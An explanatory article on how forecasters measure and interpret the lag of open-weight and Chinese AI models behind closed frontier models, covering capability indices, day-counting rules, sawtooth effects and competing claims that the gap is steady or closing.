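# How forecasters tell a stable AI capability gap from a real trend

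## What a capability gap is and how it is turned into months

A capability gap is how far one group's best AI models trail another's. Forecasters follow two such gaps most closely. One is between open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The other is between Chinese and American models. In both cases, forecasters compare the trailing group with the frontier, which is the best score any publicly available model has reached by a given date. They usually report the gap as time, for example by saying that the trailing group is "four months behind".

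The two gaps overlap because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. They still differ, because Alibaba offers its Qwen3-Max only as a service and some American companies publish weights. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model was Amazon Ergo, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one.

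Defenders care about the months because nobody can take back a model's weights once they are released. A developer can watch how customers use a closed model, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however well those resist hostile prompts. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI set it ten tasks in building software exploits. When a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skill. That time can differ from skill to skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, but similar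 in cyber tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. For people who defend computer networks, the relevant lag is therefore four months rather than six. Policymakers also use the lag between Chinese and American models as a rough sign of whether measures such as export controls on chips are slowing China's developers.

### One number per model

Measuring the gap between AI models requires a common scale, which raw test scores do not provide. A model that scores 90% on an easy benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may be weaker than one that scores 30% on a hard benchmark. Developers also choose different benchmarks, and a benchmark can no longer distinguish new models once they all score near 100%. A capability index addresses these problems by estimating a single number for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The usual method is item response theory, a statistical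 technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together.

CAISI uses the simplest version. Every model has an ability, every task has a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. In terms of odds, the formula is ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty, so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales ability so that 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds, as in chess ratings. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty,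 a model 400 points stronger should solve ten out of eleven.

A computer searches for the model abilities and test difficulties that together best fit the observed results. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. Their results on the medium test show how far apart the two models are. Once their abilities are known, their other results place the easy and hard tests on the same scale. With enough shared tests like this, forecasters can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no test was given to both. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

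The research institute Epoch AI runs a larger index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on an approach that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) worked out in detail. Epoch AI likens a model's capability to a chess player's rating and a benchmark's difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has one more ingredient, a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

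The slope matters because scores rise faster with capability on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. A steep benchmark is therefore very informative about models near its difficulty but nearly useless for the rest, which all score close to 0% or 100%.

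Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the size of the index as 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch rescales multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and if a model has run at several settings, it uses the best score on each benchmark. It leaves out any model with fewer than four usable scores. This rule directly affects gap estimates because a strong new model may go without an index score for a while. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April 2026, still had no ECI score in the table Epoch published with its lag estimate for the first five months of that year.

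The formula uses only differences, so the zero point and the size of a unit can be chosen freely. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains the points by relating them to the METR Time Horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a human. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length. At that rate, a gap of 8 points would correspond to about a threefold difference.

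Epoch also refits the whole index whenever new results come in, which changes old scores, sometimes by a lot. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, scored 134.84 in the table behind Epoch's October 2025 estimate and 140.60 in the mid-2026 table. OpenAI's o3 went from 144.16 to 147.27. Comparing the follower's score from one edition with the leader's from another could add or remove several months of lag.

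### From points to months

A chart of scores against dates shows two distances between the frontier and the follower. The score gap, G, is the vertical distance, or how many points the follower is below the frontier on a given day. The lag, L, is the horizontal distance, or how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current score.

A simple relation connects them if the frontier rises at a steady s points a month. Write F(t) for the frontier's score at time t. The follower's score today is F(t) − G. The frontier had that score L months ago, so F(t − L) = F(t) − G. But over L months the frontier climbs s × L points, so F(t − L) is also F(t) − s × L. Setting the two equal gives

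L = G / s

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). That makes s about 1.17 points a month, so a gap of 7 points equals six months. Epoch puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, which would make the same gap fourteen months. A score gap has no fixed value in months, and if the frontier speeds up, the gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same.

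The real frontier stays flat for weeks and then jumps, so G/s is a useful check on a lag but doesn't replace counting days.

### Epoch's day-by-day count

Epoch AI counted them for the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For every one of those days the procedure was the same:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those available by that day.
2. Compare it with each model that had led the field up to then.
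3. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
4. Count the days since that date. This is the lag for the day.

The average of the 148 daily lags is the published figure.

Judging whether a model is "not significantly better" requires an estimate of the uncertainty in ECI scores, since a different selection of benchmark results would have produced slightly different scores. Epoch measures this uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws a new data set at random from the existing benchmark scores, with replacement, so that some scores appear more than once and others not at all. Then it refits the entire index, and it repeats the process many times to get a complete set of ECI scores from each round. Epoch compares the follower and the former leader within the same round, which makes the comparison "paired". Pairing makes sense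 because leaving out a hard benchmark may move both models' scores together, and only the difference between them matters.

The follower counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the rounds. This standard is lenient, since Epoch will treat the two models as level even if the old leader wins 19 rounds in 20. Meeting it means only that the evidence doesn't clearly show the leader is better, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. The test is also easier to pass when scores are noisy, so a follower with few benchmark results can count as having caught up partly because its score is uncertain.

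Epoch reports that the average lag for early 2026 is four months under the 5% rule, but six months if the follower's best-estimate score must be strictly higher than the score of the model it is catching. At 14 ECI points a year, that two-month difference equals a little over 2 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

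Both rules are valid. The lenient rule gives roughly the shortest lag consistent with the data, so a defender who wants to know how soon to be ready has reason to prefer it. The strict rule is better for estimating when the follower probably overtook the old leader. A difference between a lenient figure from one source and a strict figure from another is not evidence of a trend.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute switched the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, which directly produces a range of plausible values for each score. The lag estimate from the middle of that year used the bootstrap rule.

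Both versions of that estimate use public release dates and public models. A laboratory may have had an equally strong model in-house for months before a public release, and Epoch notes that leading closed developers do not always release their best systems. Epoch expects its figures, if anything, to understate the true gap, both for this reason and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

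### One model, three lags

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and its score of 151.60 made it the highest-rated open-weight model in Epoch's table. The frontier had jumped from 150.21 to 153.45, so the model's lag that day, in months, depends on whether one counts from when the frontier reached 150.21 or from when it reached 153.45.

| Count from | Date | ECI score | Days before 20 April 2026 | Months |
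|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 256 | 8.4 |
| Release of GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 195 | 6.4 |
| Release of Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 153 | 5.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released on 18 November 2025, was the first model to score above Kimi K2.6. Counting from that date gives a gap of five months. The strict version of Epoch's rule gives the same result, because the leading model was no better than Kimi K2.6 until then. Raschka also counts this way, from the first day a closed model matched or exceeded the follower's score.

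Kimi K2.6 is 6.4 months behind, counting from the release of GPT-5 Pro, the last frontier model it matches. A reader told that Kimi K2.6 is "about as good as GPT-5" would probably count from GPT-5's release instead and get more than eight months. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with a model "released in December 2025" encourages the same method. But GPT-5 Pro took the lead two months after GPT-5, by a fifth of a point, and no other model in the table led between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash has the closest score below Kimi K2.6's, at 150.94, but it isn't the starting point because the frontier was already higher when it was released in December 2025.

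The five-month and eight-month figures differ by the time that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro spent at the top, though both are based on the same estimate of Kimi K2.6's capability. The longer the frontier goes without advancing before a jump, the more the two ways of counting differ.

Epoch's lenient rule could shorten the lag further. Gemini 3 Pro is only 1.85 points above Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 beat it in 5% of the bootstrap rounds, the count would start on 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead, and the lag would be 130 days. If Kimi K2.6 also passed against GPT-5.2 Pro, the count would start on 5 February 2026 and the lag would be 74 days. The published intervals for these models overlap widely, but they aren't enough to tell whether Kimi K2.6 passes, because the models' scores partly rise and fall together from round to round. Since the leading score rises in steps, the lag drops by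 weeks each time the trailing model passes against another former leader.

The formula L = G/s is a fair check. On 20 April the frontier model was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73, which made the score gap 6.1 points. At 1.17 points a month, that is a lag of 5.3 months, close to the strict count. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.35, which raised the score gap to 7.8 points and the formula's estimate to 6.6 months, although the calendar lag had grown by only three days.

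### The sawtooth

Those three days illustrate how a lag changes over time. The lag is today's date minus the date on which the frontier first reached the follower's score. Until a better follower comes out, the second date stays fixed, so the lag grows by one day every day, whether or not the leaders are improving. A new frontier model widens the score gap immediately but affects the lag only later, by setting a higher score for the next follower to reach. When a better follower comes out, the lag drops, so a plot of the lag over time has a sawtooth shape.

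Raschka's figures contain a clear example. They use the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose *AI Trends* describes the index as another item response theory estimate. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 29 days later, the lag was 93 days. It had grown only because time had passed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had not become worse, and there was no new information about it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score by then, 368, but this did not affect the lag.

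The 64 days are the lag at release, meaning the lag on the day a follower's model comes out, when it is at its lowest. An average over all days, such as Epoch's, has to be larger because it includes the days after release, when the lag grows. If each new leader among the followers arrives L₀ days behind and the next one comes R days later, the lag climbs from L₀ to L₀ + R and then falls back, so its daily average is L₀ + R/2. With a lag at release of 64 days and a new open-weight leader every 90 days, the daily average would be 109 days. One forecaster could therefore report a lag of two months and another three and a half months for the same models on the same index, and both would be correct.

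A reading taken on a single day is worse than either, because the lag is at its highest the day before a major open-weight release and at its lowest the day after. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind on the strict count when it came out. By 28 May, the last day of Epoch's window, no open-weight model in the table had scored higher, and the strict lag had grown to 191 days. A chart of those five weeks alone would show open-weight models falling steadily behind, and so would a chart of any other five weeks without a release.

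Epoch AI has not always averaged the gap in the same way. For its October 2025 estimate, it measured the horizontal distance between the two frontier lines at each score level and averaged over the levels, so each ECI point counted equally, rather than each day. This method also allowed for noise, by counting DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. The two kinds of average agree when the frontier lines rise in perfectly regular steps, but not when the steps are irregular, because a long wait for the next follower takes up many days but may cover only a few points. Epoch's three-month average for 2023 to 2025 and its four-month average for early 2026 therefore differ in method as well as in period.

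## The view that the lag is roughly constant

The simplest reading of these averages is that open-weight and Chinese models improve about as fast as the closed American ones, so they stay a few months behind, with some releases landing nearer to the frontier and others further away. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* said that in 2025 open-weight models had "broadly kept pace with proprietary models" and that the gap "remains steady". Keeping pace required a great deal of improvement, because OpenAI's o1 was the only reasoning model at the start of the year and GPT-5.2 led the field at the end.

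"Steady" is imprecise, and elsewhere the same review credits open-weight developers with narrowing the gap. The figures that Epoch AI and Raschka published are better evidence for a constant lag, although neither claims that the lag is constant, and Epoch AI stresses how much it varies.

### Epoch's averages

Epoch AI has used the ECI twice to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, and once to measure the gap between Chinese and American models.

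| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 7 points (90% interval 0 to 14) |
| Open-weight behind closed | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) |
| Chinese behind American | 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months (lowest 4, highest 14) | not given |

The first lag was rounded from Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5 months, which had a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, so both the four months and the 8 points of early 2026 fall within the earlier ranges. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) nevertheless described the gap as "widening slightly", and whether one extra month is a trend depends on how much five months of data can show. Supporters of a constant lag would point out that the frontier rose 33 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, according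 to Epoch AI's mid-2026 table. The followers covered nearly all of that distance, and the average score gap went from 7 points to 8.

To compare countries, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day and measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. American companies had built every frontier model since 2023. Epoch found that the gap between the countries closely resembled the one between open-weight and closed models, as the overlap between Chinese and open-weight models would suggest.

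The estimates of seven months and of three or four months differ partly because they use different rules. A one-point allowance is usually harder to meet than Epoch's lenient 5% rule, and under the strict rule the open-weight lag for early 2026 was six months. The average for China also counts every day equally, so the long wait for a Chinese model as good as GPT-4 weighs heavily in it. The formula L = G/s also gives about seven months for a score gap of 8 points at 14 points a year. The view that the lag is constant requires only that the same rule gives about the same answer in different periods.

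Two narrower measurements from autumn 2026 also showed about the same lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities and by about seven months in a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

Artificial Analysis plots the best American and Chinese scores as two lines on one chart. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares that chart with a CAISI chart on which the gap widens, and describes the Artificial Analysis lines as staying a fairly constant distance apart. This is weaker evidence than Epoch's averages because it is a judgement by eye and concerns the score gap rather than the lag.

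### The scatter between releases

Raschka's figures are useful here because they all come from a single index, the Progress Index. Raschka chose it over Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version to version. These were the lags at release of five flagship open-weight models:

- Llama 3.1 405B (Meta): 71 days
- DeepSeek-R1: 130 days
- Kimi K3: 95 days
- Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days
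- Amazon Ergo: 175 days

The average is 107 days, or three and a half months. Amazon Ergo doesn't belong on the same line as the other four, though plotting all five in order would show a sharp rise at the end. Ergo led only the American open-weight models, and its score of 323 was below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. The lag of open-weight models as a group depends on the best of them, so Ergo did not change it.

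Without Ergo, the series starts at 71 days in July 2024 and ends at 64 days in November 2026, a fall of one week in 27 months, though the lag rose to 130 days in between. Ergo is still evidence of how much lags can vary, because it came out 27 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro and its lag was 111 days longer. The lags of two flagship models released within weeks of each other can therefore differ by far more than the net change in the leading open-weight models' lag over more than two years.

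The ECI shows a similar pattern. Applying the strict count to four leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's mid-2026 table gives lags at release of 162 days for DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version, 100 days for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B of July 2025, 229 days for DeepSeek-V3.2 of December 2025 and 153 days for Kimi K2.6 of April 2026. The average is a little over five months. The lags are longer overall than Raschka's, but again the first and last differ by much less than the swings between them. A forecaster who looked only at July and December 2025 would have seen the lag more than double.

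### Why followers might keep their distance

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, could explain why the followers neither catch up nor fall further behind. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says the gap between Chinese and American models would probably be bigger without distillation. If followers learn partly from the leaders' models, every advance at the frontier gives them better outputs to train on. Followers then improve faster when the leaders do, and the lag is roughly the time they need to gather the outputs, train a model and release it.

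Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that followers can also make up for having fewer chips by using them more efficiently, as DeepSeek did when it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

Neither explanation implies a particular lag, and either could stop applying. Closed developers might make distillation harder, which would lengthen the lag, while a larger supply of chips might shorten it. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American export rules announced in January 2026 could let Chinese companies obtain 890,000 Nvidia H200 chips, more than double the number of chips Chinese manufacturers were expected to make that year. A constant lag is therefore a reasonable forecast while the conditions behind it last, and forecasters who rely on it should monitor those conditions.

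### Why the average deserves more weight than the latest release

If the lag at release has varied around one level for two years and a model then arrives with an unusually short lag, luck is probably part of the reason, such as a release just after a pause at the frontier or benchmarks that suited the model. The next model is unlikely to have the same luck, so its lag will probably be closer to the average.

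The size of the benefit is easy to work out in the simplest case. Let each lag be a fixed level plus a random part that is independent from one release to the next, with standard deviation σ (the usual size of the random part). A no-change forecast, which assumes that the next lag will equal the latest one, suffers from the randomness of both releases, so its typical error is √2 × σ, or 1.41σ. The average of n earlier releases is less noisy, and its typical error is

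√(1 + 1/n) × σ

With four releases, the average forecast has a typical error of 1.12σ. For the four models in Raschka's series other than Ergo, σ is about 30 days, so the typical error is 42 days for the no-change forecast and 33 days for the average.

The average of the first two lags would have missed Kimi K3's lag by 6 days, and the average of the first three would have missed Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 35 days. The no-change forecasts would have missed by 35 and 31 days, respectively. The average did better overall, but two forecasts are very little evidence, and Raschka's list leaves out other open-weight leaders that came between these models.

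Lags may also carry over from one release to the next. A developer that has fallen behind because it lacks chips will probably still lack them in three months. A more general forecast allows for this:

next lag = average + φ × (latest lag − average)

Here φ is the share of a deviation that persists until the next release. If φ is 0, the forecast is the average, which includes the latest lag, and if φ is 1, it is the no-change forecast. After Kimi K3.1 Pro, the latest lag was 64 days and the average was 90, so a φ of 0.25 gives a forecast of about 84 days. The average should get more weight than the latest release whenever φ is below one half. Four releases are too few to determine φ, but lags that swing from one side of the average to the other suggest that it is low.

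The latest reading is also unreliable because new models often lack scores. On 30 October 2025, the best open-weight model with an ECI score was DeepSeek-R1's May version, 10.4 points below GPT-5 and 317 days behind on the strict count. Epoch AI warned at the time that missing scores probably made the current gap look larger than it was. By mid-2026, Epoch AI had a score for Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had released in July 2025. Including that model reduces the gap on the same October day to no more than 4.4 points and the lag to no more than 197 days. Missing data had therefore added four months to the apparent lag, all at the recent end of the series, which is the part a no-change forecast is based on.

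### Whether the average hides a fall and a rise

The main objection is that an average over nearly three years doesn't show whether the lag was constant. A lag that fell and then rose could also average three months.

The underlying series does contain a large fall. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came after the same interval, the longest lag in Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lag had fallen from 14 months to zero in about two months, and it stayed at zero until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) reported a similar change between the countries, with the American lead shrinking from more than a year to less than three months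 by mid-2025.

A forecaster who relied on the long-run average in the spring of 2024 would have been badly wrong. The three-month average understates the early lag because the long wait for a match to GPT-4 covered few ECI points and so had little weight in the average.

In late 2024, as TIME reported, Epoch put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. Its 2025 estimate was three months, but this may not mean that open models caught up quickly, because the earlier estimate predates the ECI and used a different method. Estimates for Llama 3.1 405B vary widely by method. The 2024 report had it matching the first version of GPT-4 after about 16 months. Raschka's count puts it 71 days behind, a gap that goes back to the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Epoch's October 2025 estimate puts it level with the frontier.

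The three answers differ so much because the frontier was moving slowly. In the October 2025 edition of the ECI, GPT-4 scores 126, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o both score about 128, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. The frontier rose only 4 points between March 2023 and June 2024, so an error of 2 points in Llama's score could move its lag by a year. Some of the fall in the lag in 2024 was real, since open-weight models stopped trailing a model from early 2023, but its size in months is much less certain. Epoch's first estimate of a year should not be plotted on the same line as the later estimates of three and four months.

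If the lag rose again after this fall, different measurements should roughly agree on when it was lowest, but they don't. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, puts the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In Raschka's series, DeepSeek-R1 has the longest lag of the four overall leaders. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated the lag for 23 successive open-weight leaders on the Intelligence Index and found the longest, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The lags then shortened to between about 2 and 3.5 months, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. In this series the lag fell and did not rise again, and its low point came in the same months for which Epoch reported a slightly longer lag than before.

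The peak in that series is also doubtful. yaroslavvb matches DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus, but on the October 2025 ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scores more than 5 points above Claude 3 Opus and also above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first closed model to beat DeepSeek-V3 on that index was o1-preview, so the lag is 105 days, about a third of yaroslavvb's figure. The Intelligence Index relies on the hard tests of 2026, on which older models score low, and yaroslavvb warns that the ranking of the oldest models is noisy. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a chart of this kind with the ECI and did not find the same steep drop at the end.

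Given this objection, the view is defensible only for the period since the middle of 2024. The lag was far longer in 2023, while everyone was trying to match GPT-4. Since mid-2024, the leading open-weight models on Raschka's and Epoch's scales have mostly arrived between two and eight months behind, with no clear direction. A forecaster should therefore average over that period only. This is somewhat risky, because choosing the starting point after seeing the data can make a series look steadier than it is. The lag could also be drifting by a few weeks a year, which would be undetectable so far with so few releases and so much scatter.

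## The view that the gap is closing

People who think the gap is closing point to changes much larger than a few weeks a year. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity had shrunk by several months. That same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came so close to the best American models that some analysts said China had caught up.

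### The UK cyber tests

AISI has tested the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. Its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026). AISI picked them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out.

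The main test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each needing a specific skill, such as finding a software vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

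AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on simulated computer networks on their own. One network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, which left it about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself below the closed frontier. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because there are few of them, and because a model may stall because it plans poorly over long tasks, not because it lacks hacking skill.

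AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The narrow tasks better support convergence, since their lags of four and five months are both below the earlier range. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2's lag falls within the earlier range, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag of more than seven months exceeds AISI's four-to-seven-month range.

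The study has several strengths as evidence of a trend. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones, which makes it unlikely that a change of test produced the result. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind even though the closed frontier rose quickly up to February 2026.

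But the comparison is based on two models. AISI tested the 2025 models internally and gives only a range for their lags, so outsiders can't check how the individual lags were spread. The result also depends on which model the lag is counted from. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark places DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the narrow tasks between those of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Counting from GPT-5, which V4-Pro had clearly matched, would make the lag more than eight months, in the middle of the 2025 range.

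AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match later jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and neither open-weight model came near them.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from late September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete cyber exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the cyber version of the ECI, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. Epoch's lag of six to seven months is longer than AISI's four partly because GLM-5.3 was not new when Epoch scored it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were already discussing it in *Are Open Models Catching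 Up?* on 21 August, about four months after GPT-5.5 came out. The followers therefore nearly matched the April jump after about the same lag as before. This is good evidence that the lag did not grow again, but it doesn't show that the lag kept shrinking.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The model immediately beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, ran the test. The day after the announcement, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone."

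Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in the report *China has caught up in frontier AI* that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind. The report said the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

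One popular index supports this view. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model 57 points on the company's Intelligence Index, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Opus 4.8 was 49 days old and Fable 5 was 37 days old, so the lag on this index was between five and seven weeks.

Kimi K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark whose tasks Artificial Analysis keeps private, so Moonshot could not have prepared the model by studying the questions. The tasks involve office work with thousands of input files, and models have to produce work such as spreadsheets and presentations. Kimi K3 scored 1,543, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, had scored 816.

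Broader measures gave a longer lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) combined early results from Epoch AI and Moonshot into a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Raschka's figure for the same model falls in between.

| Scale | Kimi K3's lag | Start of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 |
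| Progress Index (Raschka) | 95 days, or 3.1 months | First closed model with an equal or higher score |
| Preliminary ECI (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | GPT-5.4 Pro or GPT-5.3-Codex |

Raschka counts to the day the weights came out and scaling01 to the announcement, which explains about 11 days of the difference between the first two rows. The rest of the difference comes from the tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, as scaling01 points out, and Kimi K3 was unusually good at those. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. In the first government tests, UK AISI and CAISI also found it well below the newest closed models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot itself acknowledged, in a passage Clark quotes,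 that Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The claim that the gap fell from six or eight months to a few weeks therefore mixes two scales. In April, according to Axios, CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. But yaroslavvb put DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the same month, only 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index. Measured on that index alone, the gap fell from 2.2 months to about a month and a half, a drop of less than a month that rests on one release, Kimi K3.

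The score gap on the ECI narrowed for a while, from an average of 8 points in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, to 5 points on 1 September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The leading score then rose from Fable 5's 160 to 169, which Epoch AI reported for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by 23 October. Mozilla's report says in one heading that open models "caught up" and in the next line that the gap "resets every release cycle". The second description fits the figures better.

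### Trends over several years

One release may do well by luck, so the better argument for convergence uses a longer record. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Because benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve, they chose a few typical benchmarks for each era. They ran most of the tests themselves and measured how long open-weight models took to match that era's first important closed model.

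OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 matched it after 8.5 months. Opus 4.5 began the era of agents in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 matched it after 4.8 months, about half as long. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

This would be a powerful trend if it held, but it comes from only three intervals, and the last one depends on the choice of starting model. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. If the last interval starts from GPT-5.2, the gap falls by less than a third between the second and third eras, instead of by almost half. The analysis starts from Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent. That choice is reasonable, but it accounts for much of the halving.

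The time taken to match the first model of an era also differs from the lag behind the frontier. While DeepSeek was catching up to o1-preview, Google and OpenAI released stronger reasoning models. On the strict ECI count, the lag at release hardly changed between the two eras. It was 162 days for DeepSeek-R1's May version and 153 days for Kimi K2.6. Followers may be getting faster at copying each new kind of model without getting much closer to the best model available at the time.

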